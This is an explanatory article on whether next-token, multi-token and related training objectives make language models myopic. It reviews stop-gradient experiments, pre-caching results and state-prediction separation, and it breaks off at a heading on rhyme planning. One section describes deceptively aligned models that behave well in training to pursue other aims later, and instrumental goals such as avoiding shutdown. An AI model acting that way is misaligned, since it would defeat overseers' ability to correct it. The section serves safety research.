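# Do multi-token, sequence-level and diffusion training objectives change how myopic a language model is?

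## What myopia means and what next-token training rewards

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train most language models by next-token prediction (NTP). The model receives the beginning of a text, assigns a probability to every possible next piece, or token, and gets a better score the more probability it gave to the token that actually follows. Each score concerns only one token, so the method looks short-sighted, and AI safety researchers adopted the word "myopia" to discuss whether the resulting models are short-sighted too. Developers have also tried objectives in which the model predicts several tokens at once, restores hidden parts of a passage, predicts a numerical representation of the coming text, or is scored on a whole sequence. Whether any of these makes a model look further ahead depends on what "looking ahead" means, and "myopia" has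 referred to at least three different properties. It also depends on the baseline, since NTP already rewards some kinds of foresight but not others.

### How next-token training works

A token is a word or a fragment of a word. Given the tokens so far, a language model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities that add up to one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example in which a model, after "So long and thanks for", might assign a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and smaller probabilities to "your" and "that". An autoregressive model writes text from left to right by picking a token from this distribution, appending it, and computing a new distribution for the next position.

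Training uses text that already exists. At each position the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token. Over T predictions the average is

L = −(1/T) × Σ log p(wₜ₊₁ | w₁, …, wₜ)

where the sum runs over the positions t = 1 to T. With logarithms to base 2 the loss comes in bits: a token to which the model gave probability 1 costs nothing, and a token to which it gave one quarter costs two bits. After each position the training procedure ignores the model's guess and supplies the true token. The name for this is teacher forcing. It means that a bad guess at one position does no damage to the input at the next.

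The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss changes with each adjustable weight in the network. Gradient descent moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. A transformer, the usual architecture, computes a vector called a hidden state at every position and layer, and attention lets each position use the hidden states of earlier positions. The gradient passes backward through the same connections, so an error at the fortieth token changes the weights partly through what the network computed at the tenth. A stop-gradient blocks the gradient at a chosen quantity by treating it as fixed, so the error doesn't change the weights through the computation that produced it.

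Some methods train on text that the current version of the model has just generated, which a textbook from the publisher Manning calls on-policy data. Policy-gradient methods use such data. The model writes completions, a reward function scores them, and the update raises the log-probability of completions that did better than expected and lowers that of the others. A designer using on-policy data has to decide whether the gradient should include the model's influence on the sampled text or exclude it with a stop-gradient. The choice makes no difference with text from a fixed source, as *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) points out, because the source does not depend on the model's weights.

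Many of these objectives compare the model's distribution q with a target distribution p by means of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which has two directions. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) writes them out for a single next-token prediction, with the sum over all tokens v:

forward KL = Σ p(v) × log( p(v) / q(v) )

reverse KL = Σ q(v) × log( q(v) / p(v) )

Both are zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Forward KL averages over the target's samples, so it is large when the model gives little probability to outputs the target often produces. Reverse KL averages over the model's own samples, so it is large when the model produces outputs that are rare under the target. Reverse KL becomes infinite if the model gives any probability to a token that has zero probability under the target.

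### Three kinds of myopia

The relevant distinctions come from *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (janus, 2023), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety. The post is credited to janus, but the acknowledgements list janus as one of the reviewers, which suggests another author. According to a closing note, a human supplied the ideas and GPT-4 wrote most of the text.

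A model has cognitive myopia if it computes nothing about what comes after the next token. Next-token training does not encourage this. In a transcript of a chess game between strong players, the target at each step is a single move, but the player chose that move after considering the opponent's replies, so a model that works out some of those replies will predict the move better. The essay *Next token prediction is a misleading term* gives a similar example of a spy who wants to drive like everyone else. The spy makes one turn at a time but needs a map and a plausible destination for the turns to look natural, because other drivers have destinations.

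Prediction myopia, which the post also calls value myopia, is a different property. A model has it if it never gives up accuracy on the present token to gain accuracy on later ones. This trade-off arises because a network has a fixed number of layers of fixed width, so it can do only so much work at each position. Suppose a text contains a hard sum, then two sentences of polite filler, then the answer. A network that uses part of its capacity during the filler to work on the sum may predict the filler slightly worse and the answer much better. The training loss adds up all the positions, so training favours this exchange, which a prediction-myopic model would never make.

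janus cites an interpretability result known as ROME as evidence that real models do this sort of advance work. After the words "The Eiffel Tower", a model retrieves facts about the tower, such as its location, although the next word is almost certainly "is". The example is suggestive, but it does not establish a sacrifice. Retrieving the location may cost the prediction of "is" nothing, and in other sentences the same facts could help with the very next word.

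A model is consequence-blind if the effect of an output on later inputs or outputs plays no part in determining that output. For example, a model would not be consequence-blind if it opened stories with "Once" more often than the training texts do, because "upon a time" is then easy to predict. The extra probability on "Once" would come from the word's effect on the rest of the text, not from how often stories in the training data open with it.

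People often mix up the last two properties, which janus calls one of the most common confusions about the subject. A model can compute something now for use in a later prediction without steering the text to make it easier to predict. A chess predictor can search ten moves ahead and still be entirely consequence-blind, because it uses the search only to predict the current move. Saying that language models are or are not myopic is therefore not very informative without specifying which property is meant. *Simulator framing and confusions about LLMs* lists the claim that GPT-style transformers are "purely myopic" as a confusion, though with some doubt that anyone holds it.

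### Why safety researchers wanted myopic models

Interest in myopia came largely from a worry about deception. A deceptively aligned model would behave well in training because good behaviour now preserves its chance to pursue some other aim later. This plan sacrifices a present benefit for a future one, and it works only through the effects of the model's own actions. A model that never makes such sacrifices, or whose outputs do not depend on their effects, would have no reason to deceive in this way. janus extends the reasoning to other instrumental goals, which are pursued as a means to something else, such as gathering resources or avoiding shutdown.

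This argument has weaknesses. A consequence-blind predictor of human writing will still predict people who lie and people who seek power, and anyone who acts on its text will face the consequences. In the post's terms, the scheme then belongs to the simulated character and not to the simulator. This distinction is real, but the scheme can still harm the person who acts on the text. Indifference to later reward is also a weaker safeguard than it first appears, because an agent with no stake in the future might still act as though it had one. The post mentions acausal trade, which is cooperation between agents that cannot influence one another, as one possible reason.

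The bigger gap is between an objective and the model it produces. Many different networks can score equally well on the same training texts. One of them might have goals that reach far beyond the next token and predict well because good predictions serve those goals. Researchers call the problem of matching a model's learned goals to its training objective inner alignment. Commenting on janus's post, the researcher Caspar Oesterheld added the same caveat to an otherwise reassuring analysis, saying that the built-in tendencies of the learning process might favour a model that understands its own situation and is extremely non-myopic. An argument that an objective never rewards steering therefore shows only that one source of pressure is absent.

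It is also hard to test a finished model for myopia. *Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI ADS* concerns a set of small tests for whether a system pursues hidden incentives to change its own inputs. In a discussion of it, one commenter doubted that anyone can yet distinguish a model's own behaviour from behaviour it simulates. A model that steers a conversation may be imitating a person who steers conversations. One suggestion was to run the tests far from anything in the training data, perhaps in an invented language, where the model would have less to imitate.

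### What the loss rewards on fixed text

The case that next-token training does not reward steering is short, and it begins with the chain rule of probability. The probability of a whole text equals the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

log p(w₁, …, w_T) = Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

The right-hand side is the next-token loss, apart from its sign and the averaging. Training a model to give high probability to entire texts therefore minimises the same thing as training it token by token with teacher forcing. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) describe a consequence they call the chain-rule defence. For every distribution over sequences, there is a next-token predictor that represents it exactly, and sampling from that predictor one token at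 a time reproduces the distribution. This includes the distribution of texts by people who plan carefully before they write.

Bachmann and Nagarajan consider the defence insufficient because it concerns what a predictor can represent, and training may fail to find that predictor. A familiar objection about generation is that a model that errs with probability 0.01 at each step will make at least one error in 200 tokens more than 86 percent of the time. Bachmann and Nagarajan reply that such a model may still have learned a good plan but fail to carry it out, and they insist on distinguishing training from generation.

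The other half of the case is that logarithmic loss is a proper score. A score is proper if a forecaster does best, on average, by reporting the true probabilities. Suppose that after some opening the next token follows the distribution p and the model reports q. The model's expected loss is

−Σ p(v) log q(v) = −Σ p(v) log p(v) + Σ p(v) log( p(v) / q(v) )

The first term on the right is the entropy of the text, which the model cannot affect. The second is the forward KL divergence from the formula above, which reaches its minimum of zero only when q equals p. So a model with unlimited capacity, which can set its prediction after each opening independently of the others, minimises the loss by predicting the true conditional probabilities every time. Those same predictions also minimise the loss over the next ten tokens or the whole text, so such a model doesn't have to trade next-token accuracy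 for long-run accuracy.

Under teacher forcing, the input at position t + 1 comes from the training text, whatever the model predicted at position t. Putting all its probability on an easy word would therefore not change what the model has to predict next.

### A two-token example

In a very small example language, each text has two tokens. The first is A with probability 0.4 or B with probability 0.6. The second is always x after A, and is w, x, y or z with equal probability after B. A model that could choose the first token to make the second easier to predict would choose A, because B leaves two bits of uncertainty about the second token and A leaves none.

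Let q be the probability that the model gives to A, and suppose that its second-token predictions are already perfect. The expected loss over the pair, in bits, is

−0.4 log q − 0.6 log(1 − q) + 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 2

The weights 0.4 and 0.6 in the last two terms are frequencies in the training text, so only the first two terms depend on q. The slope of their sum is zero where 0.4/q = 0.6/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.4.

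| Probability given to A | First-token loss (bits) | Second-token loss (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.12 | 1.20 | 2.32 |
| 0.4 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 2.17 |
| 0.6 | 1.09 | 1.20 | 2.29 |
| 0.9 | 2.05 | 1.20 | 3.25 |

A model that assigns A more than its true probability has a higher loss at the first token and no lower loss at the second. At q = 0.9, its loss exceeds the minimum by 1.08 bits, which is exactly the forward KL divergence between the true first-token distribution and the model's.

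The result would change if the model's own first token determined which second token it had to predict. The second-token loss would then be 2 × (1 − q) bits, and a model could reduce it to zero by always producing A. Losses computed on text the model generates can contain such a term. Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, prove that one such loss favours tokens after which a model already agrees with its teacher.

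Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, can still miss the most probable pair during generation. In the example, it picks B because 0.6 exceeds 0.4, then takes one of four equally likely second tokens and ends with a pair whose probability is 0.15. The most probable pair is A x, at 0.4. Dive into Deep Learning's *Beam Search* gives a longer example, in which the greedy four-token sequence has probability 0.048, while a sequence that takes the second-best token at the second step has probability 0.054. The chapter's remedy, beam search, keeps several candidate sequences at once. With two candidates, it finds A x in the small language using the same weights and probabilities, so the short-sightedness came from the decoding rule.

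Sampling at a lowered temperature shows the same thing. This common setting divides the logits by a number below 1, which sharpens the distribution. A temperature of 0.5 in effect squares each probability and rescales the results. Doing this token by token cuts the chance of A from 0.40 to about 0.31, whereas sharpening the distribution over whole pairs would raise it to 0.64. Plain sampling at temperature 1 avoids the discrepancy and yields A in 40 percent of texts, matching the training data.

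All of this assumes that the training text is fixed. That is true of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and of instruction tuning, in which the model learns from written examples of instructions and good responses under the same loss. It is not true of what Jurafsky and Martin call preference alignment when that stage uses reinforcement learning, because the model then writes complete responses and is scored on them. janus raises a subtler problem, which is that training corpora contain more and more text written by language models, so the data are no longer fully independent of how such models behave. The text is still fixed within one training run, so the calculation above holds, but it becomes unclear how a model should generalise when it is partly predicting itself.

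### The dispute over sacrificed accuracy

janus's post also claims that a transformer "can and will implicitly sacrifice next-token prediction accuracy" for accuracy over a longer horizon. That seems to contradict the argument from proper scores, under which the best prediction of the next token is also the best for the long run. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, asked in the comments whether the claim was meant to hold even with infinite capacity, and requested a simple example if so. Oesterheld replied that it does not hold there, and that he did not read the post as saying so. Some intermediate computations serve both the next token and, say, the twentieth. When there is not enough room to serve both fully, training has to strike a balance between them. With unlimited room there is nothing to balance.

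In another comment under the post, Oesterheld gives a toy model that shows where the trade happens. Each data point consists of an input x, a first answer z₁ and a second answer z₂. A shared component f turns x into an internal representation. g₁ predicts z₁ from that representation, and g₂ predicts z₂ from the representation and the true z₁. Training adjusts f and g₁ to reduce the error on z₁, and f and g₂ to reduce the error on z₂.

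The component g₁ never receives a gradient from the second answer, so training does not adjust it to improve that answer. Suppose that z₁ is the x-th Fibonacci number and z₂ is the next one, and that g₁ is large enough to compute Fibonacci numbers but g₂ is not. For x = 10, the first answer is 55. Training will not lead g₁ to output 55.0000000000034, which encodes the previous number, 34, in distant decimal places so that g₂ could add it to 55 and get 89. The extra digits would make the first answer slightly wrong, and g₂ would never receive them because its input is the true 55.

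Both errors, however, shape the shared component f. If f is small, or its output has to be, f will be somewhat less useful for predicting z₁ than it could be, because it must also help predict z₂. In this sense the whole model lacks prediction myopia, but it remains consequence-blind. Oesterheld considers a case close to the two-token language, in which z₁ = 0 guarantees z₂ = 0 while z₁ = 1 leads to something complicated. He concludes that g₁ will not predict 0 more often for that reason. He adds that the conclusion for f depends on teacher forcing. If g₂ received the output of g₁ during training, with no stop-gradient in between, training would push f to shape that output to help g₂.

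In a transformer, the hidden states at earlier positions act as f because they affect the prediction at their own position and, through attention, the predictions at later ones. A transformer with limited capacity trained on the two-token language might therefore give A a probability of 0.38 or 0.43, because it used some of that capacity on the four continuations of B. There would be no particular reason for the error to favor A. Experiments with stop-gradients in the attention layers could help measure how much accuracy real models give up at one position to improve later predictions. janus mentions only informal runs, without published figures, in which the stop-gradients hurt larger models more.

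## Next-token training with the signal from later tokens removed

Only the gradient that passes back from later tokens through attention rewards a network for preparing for those tokens. Stop-gradients can block it without changing the data, the architecture or the next-token loss. An experimenter can then compare the resulting model with an ordinary one to measure how much such preparation improves prediction. If the two predict text about equally well, the ordinary model gains little from preparing for later tokens.

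### Splitting the gradient

A transformer uses the same weights at every position. To see where a gradient comes from, it helps to pretend that each position has its own copy of them. The copy at position 10 affects the loss at position 10. It also affects the losses at positions 11, 12 and beyond, which attend to the hidden states it produced. It has no effect on the loss at position 9, because attention only reaches backward. If ℓⱼ is the loss at position j, and ∇ᵢℓⱼ is the gradient of that loss with respect to the copy of the weights at position i, the gradient for the whole text is, apart from averaging,

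∇L = Σ ∇ᵢℓᵢ + Σ ∇ᵢℓⱼ

where the first sum runs over all positions i, and the second over all pairs in which j comes after i. The first sum adjusts what the network does at each position to improve the prediction made there, and the second adjusts it to improve later predictions.

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) deletes the second sum and calls the result myopic training. In the paper's implementation, later positions receive a copy of the earlier hidden states with a stop-gradient applied. The model can still read the entire past, in training and in use, but an error at a later position no longer changes how the network computes the hidden states at earlier ones.

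The future part of the gradient does not seem to dominate training, even though it has many more terms than the present part (2,016 against 64 in a text with 64 predictions). In checkpoints from the training of Pythia-410M, a publicly available language model, Wu and colleagues found that the present part was consistently larger.

They also proved that myopic training converges to weights that are myopic in a precise sense if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single minimum) and depends more on the computation at the present position than on the computation at past ones. Real networks don't have bowl-shaped losses, so the theorem supports the method but doesn't guarantee its effect on a language model.

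### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Earlier researchers had found that a simple classifier can partly predict tokens several places ahead from the hidden state at one position alone. Wu and colleagues distinguished two explanations. In pre-caching, the network computes something at one position because it will be useful at later positions, though it does not help the present prediction. With breadcrumbs, the features that best serve the present prediction also happen to help later ones, without any pressure on the network to make them do so. In the Eiffel Tower example, looking up the location is pre-caching if it helps only with a later sentence, and leaves a breadcrumb if it also helps predict the next word.

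The myopia gap is meant to separate the two. Weights θ̃ count as myopic if no other weights would do better at the present predictions while θ̃ goes on computing the past:

θ̃ minimises Σ ℓᵢ(θ̃, …, θ̃, θ) over θ

The last argument is the weights at position i, and the others are the weights at earlier positions. The myopia gap is the lowest loss achievable with myopic weights minus the lowest loss achievable with any weights. A gap near zero means that breadcrumbs are enough to get close to the lowest achievable loss.

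A large gap would show that the signal from later tokens is useful. It would not show that the model pays for this with present accuracy, because a hidden state with room to spare could carry the extra features for free. A second quantity, the local myopia bonus, comes closer to measuring the price. It starts from a model θ* that has already been through ordinary training, keeps that model's hidden states for the past, and allows new weights to take over the present prediction with no duty towards later positions:

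bonus = max over θ of Σ [ ℓᵢ(θ*, …, θ*) − ℓᵢ(θ*, …, θ*, θ) ]

A positive bonus means that θ* predicted the present token less well than a network of its size could have with the same past. A prediction-myopic model would never make this sacrifice. Wu and colleagues point out that the gap can be small even when the bonus is large, because a model that devotes much of its computation to later tokens may lose nearly as much accuracy at the present position as it gains at later ones.

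### Tasks that require advance work

To check that transformers can learn pre-caching at all, Wu and colleagues built a task that is very hard without it. The model reads a sequence of random numbers x₁, x₂, and so on, each with a flag. When the flag is off, the target is simply the current number. When the flag is on, which happens with probability p, the target is a sum over the previous ten numbers:

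yₙ = sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)

The current target never includes the sine of the current number. A two-layer network can still do well by computing that sine in its first layer at every position, so that later positions only have to add ten already computed sines in their second layer. A network that does not do this must compute ten sines at once in a single layer.

The model learned the efficient method under ordinary training but not under myopic training. At p = 0.3, the ordinary model's error was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03, on a scale where always answering zero gives 1.26. At p = 0.01, the errors were 0.096 and 1.10. The ordinary model computed the sines even in this case, where about 90 percent of them are never needed (the chance that none of the next ten flags is on is 0.99¹⁰, or 0.904). A linear probe, which estimates a quantity as a weighted sum of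 the numbers in a hidden state, recovered sin(10xₙ) after the first layer but not before it. The probe could not have computed the sine from x, since x and sin(10x) have almost no linear relation.

Multiplication is a less artificial test. Wu and colleagues trained models with the small GPT-2 architecture to multiply numbers of up to eight digits. When multiplying a four-digit number by an eight-digit one, the ordinary model got 99 percent of the answers exactly right and the myopic model 26 percent. They then padded factors of at most five digits with zeros, to either five or ten digits. The extra zeros carry no information, but they give the network more positions for computation before it must produce the answer. With the longer padding, the ordinary model improved to 99 percent on pairs of five-digit numbers, while the myopic model fell from 39 percent to 5 percent. Wu and colleagues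 suggest that the myopic model did not benefit from the extra positions, because its training does not reward useful computation at the zeros, and that it had to search a longer input for the relevant digits.

### The gap in language

These tasks don't show how much pre-caching ordinary text requires. Wu and colleagues trained two 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models from random weights, one with the full gradient and one with the myopic gradient. The training data was 4.6 million 64-token passages from MS MARCO, a reading-comprehension dataset. To estimate the local myopia bonus, they trained a third model of the same design that read the full-gradient model's frozen hidden states at earlier positions. A fourth model had no access to earlier positions. The losses below are in nats, the natural-logarithm unit; one nat is about 1.44 bits.

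| GPT-2 model | Loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| New network reading the ordinary model's past | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopia gap is 0.12 nats, so the myopic model gave the true token roughly 11 percent less probability on a typical prediction. Access to earlier tokens lowers the ordinary model's loss by 2.05 nats. The myopic model achieved 1.93 nats of that reduction, or 94 percent, using hidden states that were not shaped by the loss on later tokens. Breadcrumbs therefore account for most of the benefit a small model gets from its context.

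The local myopia bonus is only 0.02 nats, so by this estimate the ordinary model gives up very little accuracy on the next token to prepare for later ones. On a long text from a collection of old books, the myopic model beat the ordinary one at the start of the sequence, where there was little earlier text to draw on and it could use all its capacity to predict the next token. It fell behind as the earlier text grew longer. The training passages had only 64 tokens, so these results don't cover preparation over hundreds or thousands of tokens, where it might help more.

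Larger models depend more on the signal from later tokens. Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and found that the gap widened with size from 70 million upward. However, they started from the published checkpoints, which ordinary training had produced, rather than from random weights, and continued training for 10 million short sequences with one gradient or the other. The larger gap could mean that large models benefit more from pre-caching, or partly that they had already learned more of it and lost more when the signal that maintained it was removed. The largest model also had more opportunity to drift, because its batches were an eighth the size of the smallest model's and it took eight times as many update steps.

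The informal runs that janus mentions came from Conjecture, an AI safety company, and pointed to the same conclusion. Researchers there trained four ordinary and four myopic transformers, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and tuned the training settings separately for each architecture. At the smallest size, the myopic transformer performed only minimally worse than the ordinary one. The researchers warned against treating the runs as strong evidence.

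### How useless features get learned

The division into present and future does not account for weight sharing across positions. A feature that is useless at position 10 may be useful for the prediction at position 30. Training then adjusts the weights to compute it at position 30, and because position 10 uses the same weights, the feature appears there too, even if no gradient passes between the two positions.

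Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, extended this into a three-part split of the gradient, defined relative to one hidden state at a given position and layer. The direct part comes from the loss at the same position and passes through that hidden state. The pre-cached part also passes through it, but comes from the loss at a later position. The shared part does not pass through it, and affects it only because every position uses the same weights. The three parts add up exactly to the full gradient.

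To find out which part of the update produced a given feature, they train a model to completion, fit a linear probe for the feature, and then retrain the model from the same starting weights on the same data in the same order. At each step of the second run, they measure how far each part of the update moves the probe's output on the hidden state towards its final value. They add up these movements over all steps to get each part's total influence.

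They applied the method to the board game Othello, in which a move is legal only if it captures opposing pieces. A transformer that learns to predict legal moves from lists of past moves also comes to represent the board. Some occupied squares matter for the next move because flipping the piece there would change which moves are legal. Probes recovered these squares more accurately than the other occupied squares, and the difference grew in deeper layers.

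The difference comes from direct influence. Its 95 percent interval was 2.85 to 12.38 for squares that mattered and −4.69 to 2.74 for squares that did not, which is indistinguishable from zero. The model still learned the squares that did not matter, through pre-cached influence (0.55 to 3.05) and shared influence (2.93 to 9.91). Most of the representation of these squares therefore seems to come from weight sharing, with a smaller portion from preparation for later moves. The result rests on one training run and sixteen central squares, but it shows that finding a currently useless feature in a model is not enough to establish pre-caching.

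Removing the pre-cached part nevertheless made the Othello model train less stably, kept it from reaching the ordinary model's performance, and left it with a much worse representation of the board. In a smaller task that shows why, the model sees ten random tokens and must then name the token that most often followed "A". A two-layer transformer can solve this if its first attention layer marks each token that comes after an "A" and its second layer gathers the marked tokens. Marking a token doesn't help the model at that point, because the next token is still random. Ordinary models reached 99 percent accuracy and myopic ones 76 percent. When the task was only to name the most frequent token so far, which takes a single attention step, the standard myopic model did as well as the ordinary one. Myopic training therefore hurts performance most when one attention layer has to prepare information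 for another.

### Two very different gaps

Rofin and colleagues found a far larger gap on language than Wu and colleagues had. They trained small transformers on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Over ten runs, the myopic models averaged a loss of 3.29, compared with 2.53 for the ordinary ones. This gap of 0.76 nats is more than six times the GPT-2 figure. If the Pythia trend holds generally, model size cannot explain the difference, because these models had only four layers of width 128 and should have shown a smaller gap than GPT-2.

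One likely cause is that the two groups cut the gradient in different places. When position 30 attends to position 10, the network multiplies the hidden state at position 10 by two weight matrices to produce a key, which determines how much attention position 10 receives, and a value, which is the content passed on. Wu and colleagues put the stop-gradient on the hidden state, before these multiplications. The loss at position 30 can therefore still adjust both matrices, so the model can learn to extract information from earlier hidden states, but this loss doesn't train it to make those states more useful. Rofin and colleagues describe a cut after the multiplications. The matrices then learn only from each position's attention to itself, so the model gets no direct training in how to extract information from earlier tokens. This seems likely to raise the loss for reasons that have little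 to do with pre-caching. Neither paper compares the two cuts on the same model, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The amount of training may matter too. The TinyStories models trained for 1,000 steps on about 65 million tokens, many of them repeated, whereas the GPT-2 models trained on about 290 million. Some of the 0.76 could be a delay that longer training would reduce, although the curves were far apart from very early on. Four layers also give a later position little depth in which to redo work that an earlier position skipped. And children's stories often repeat names and phrases. Copying a name from earlier in a story often takes two attention layers, one to record which token came before which and one to search that record, much like the "A" task. These explanations are all inferences. The 0.12 is probably the better estimate of what pre-caching itself contributes in a small language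 model, since that experiment left the reading side of attention intact.

The TinyStories models do help show what pre-caching is for. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical roles worked about equally well on myopic and ordinary models, and direct influence accounted for most of these features. The exception was a feature that tracks how far into the original story a token lies. In the middle layers, its pre-cached influence exceeded its direct influence, and the pre-cached influence appeared partway through training. Models apparently learn simple syntax from predicting the next word, but learning some of the information about position in the story depends on the losses at later tokens.

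### Look-ahead without pre-caching

Retraining a large model twice takes too much compute, so Rofin and colleagues relied on a substitute method for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, a language model from Google. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a hidden state down into thousands of features, each active on only a few inputs. They switched off one feature at one position and used KL divergence to measure how much the model's predictions changed at the next token and at the tokens after it. The ratio of later change to immediate change estimates how pre-cached a feature is near the end of training. It ranged from 0.002 to more than 13,000. Features related to code and formal text structure were common at both extremes. Features for class and method definitions, control flow and software licences were among those with the most delayed effects.

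They then trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places further ahead from a middle-layer hidden state, and checked which features the maps relied on. At every distance, this reliance was negatively correlated with how pre-cached a feature was, so features that mainly serve the immediate prediction contributed more than features with delayed effects. This is the expected result under the breadcrumbs explanation. If pre-caching made future tokens readable in advance, the most pre-cached features should have contributed most.

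Two examples show how this is possible. A feature recording that the text is inside a function definition may affect many later tokens without revealing what the third one from now will be. A feature that identifies the topic helps predict the next word and also makes several nearby words easier to guess. The test measured only linear readability over short distances, and its maps had to work for text of every kind, so it could miss rare cases in which a model settles on a particular word in advance, as with rhymes. For general text, though, the ability to decode future tokens from a hidden state is poor evidence that the model put them there for later use.

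### Giving each job its own stream

Myopic training optimizes a hidden state only for predicting the next token, not for serving later positions. Another approach keeps both functions but gives each its own computation. If the two compete for capacity, separating them should lower the loss even though the objective stays the same.

*The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) tested this by inserting a learned marker token after every text token. The network reads the text token in the first position (the text slot) and predicts the next token at the marker (the prediction slot). Later positions can attend to all earlier text slots, but only to the prediction slots of the last 64 tokens. Both slots use the same weights, so the method adds almost no parameters. The gradient from distant losses now falls on the text slots, which make no predictions, and training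 puts little pressure on the prediction slots to carry information for later tokens.

The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 53 million to 1.678 billion parameters, on 20 billion tokens of educational web text. Separation lowered the loss by 0.042 nats at the smallest size and by 0.068 at the largest. Because the extra slot also adds computation, they trained two control models at each size. The "delayed state" control has the same two slots per token, but distant positions read the same slot that makes the prediction. The "double memory" control keeps every slot of both kinds available to all later positions.

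| Parameters | Ordinary | Double memory | Delayed state | Separate streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 million | 3.107 | 3.073 | 3.086 | 3.065 |
| 131 million | 2.858 | 2.829 | 2.829 | 2.810 |
| 379 million | 2.648 | 2.610 | 2.611 | 2.591 |
| 831 million | 2.537 | 2.495 | 2.491 | 2.470 |
| 1.678 billion | 2.458 | 2.411 | 2.410 | 2.390 |

The separated model did better than the controls at every size, so neither extra computation nor extra memory explains the whole gain. Delayed state uses exactly as much computation as the separated model, and the difference between them does not grow with size: it is 0.021, 0.019, 0.020, 0.021 and 0.020 nats from the smallest model to the largest. The rise in the total gain from 0.042 to 0.068 nats therefore comes from the additional step of computation, which both models have. On these figures, competition between the two jobs accounts for about 0.02 nats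 of the gain at each size, with no sign that the effect is larger in larger models.

That estimate may be somewhat low, because the control, delayed state, already has a little separation. Its text slots make no predictions either, and later positions can read them for 64 tokens. Most of the results also come from single training runs. In three runs of each design at 131 million parameters, on half the data, the separated model led delayed state by 0.015, a statistically significant difference.

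Another variant reverses the roles, predicting from the text slot and keeping the marker slot for later positions. It also separates the two jobs, but it did worse at every window length and collapsed when the window was short. Separating the jobs is evidently not enough, and it also matters which slot does which job.

For a given slot, Monea and colleagues also measured the size of the gradient from a loss k tokens ahead relative to the gradient from the present loss. At every distance up to 512 tokens, this ratio was higher for the separated model's text slots than for an ordinary transformer's positions, and lower for its prediction slots. Once trained, the separated model also relied more on older stored state than the delayed-state model did. When they cut off access to state more than 64 positions back, the separated model's loss rose 1.4 to 2.2 times as much.

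### What separation is worth at equal cost

Doubling the slots nearly doubles the computation needed for training, and an ordinary model could use that extra computation for more parameters or more text. At small compute budgets, the best ordinary model outperformed the best separated one by 0.045 nats. The two designs performed equally well at about 2 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, and the separated design did slightly better beyond that.

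Two later papers reduced the overhead. In *Almost Free State Prediction Separation*, Langford, Godey and colleagues (2026) let the prediction stream read from the text stream but pass nothing to later positions. Gradients from later losses therefore cannot reach the computation that makes a prediction, so the separation is stricter than with the 64-token window. In a model with about 1 billion parameters, the change lowered the loss by 0.028 nats after 100 billion tokens. When they trained the ordinary model on extra text to match the number of operations, its loss was 0.006 nats lower than that of the modified model.

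Starting the separation later also made little difference. A model that switched from ordinary training after 42.5 percent of the run got 94 percent of the gain, and one that switched at 75 percent got 71 percent. Most of the improvement came within about 15 billion tokens of the switch. An ordinary model's hidden states are thus already good enough to serve later positions, and training quickly recovers whatever was lost by combining the two jobs. Without a control like delayed state, though, we can't tell how much of the 0.028 gain comes from separation and how much from the second pass through the network.

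Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, removed the extra overhead by dividing an ordinary model's layers between two towers with separate weights. Six layers build a state for each token and six predict from it, whereas all twelve do both jobs in the ordinary model. The two models match in computation and in parameters, excluding the vocabulary tables. The direct counterpart of the earlier design, in which each prediction layer reads the state layer at its own depth, reached a loss of 2.838, compared with 2.865 for the ordinary transformer. A version in which every prediction layer reads the state tower's final output reached 2.801.

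More than half of the modified version's advantage thus comes from reading a more processed state, which improves how information flows through the network and would help even if the two jobs did not compete. The advantage over the ordinary transformer was 0.074, 0.079, 0.064 and 0.042 nats at four sizes from 11.5 million to 327 million parameters. It narrowed at the largest size, whereas the earlier experiments had found that it widened there.

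Kim's probes show that when each tower has only one task, the state tower retains information about the preceding token up to its last layer but never becomes a good predictor of the next one. A probe on its final layer had a next-token loss of 4.8 to 5.4 nats, close to the 5.24 of a table that uses only the current token. Probes on the prediction towers reached 3.5 to 3.7. An ordinary transformer has to hold both kinds of information in one vector, and information about the preceding token drops abruptly in the last two of its twelve layers as information about the next token replaces it.

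Three different comparisons therefore give similar estimates of how much combining the jobs raises the loss: 0.02 nats for the local myopia bonus in GPT-2, about 0.02 for separation beyond delayed state, and 0.027 for two towers at equal compute. The bonus counts only accuracy lost at the present token, while the other two also include whatever later predictions gain from a better state. The models and data also differ, so the agreement is partly luck. But the results support the prediction that a network of limited capacity, trained only on the next token, gives up a little accuracy on the present token to predict later ones better, and they suggest that the effect is around one percent of the loss. The text in all these experiments is fixed, so the preparation improves predictions of later tokens without giving the model any reason to influence what those tokens are.

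## Rhymes planned by ordinary next-token models

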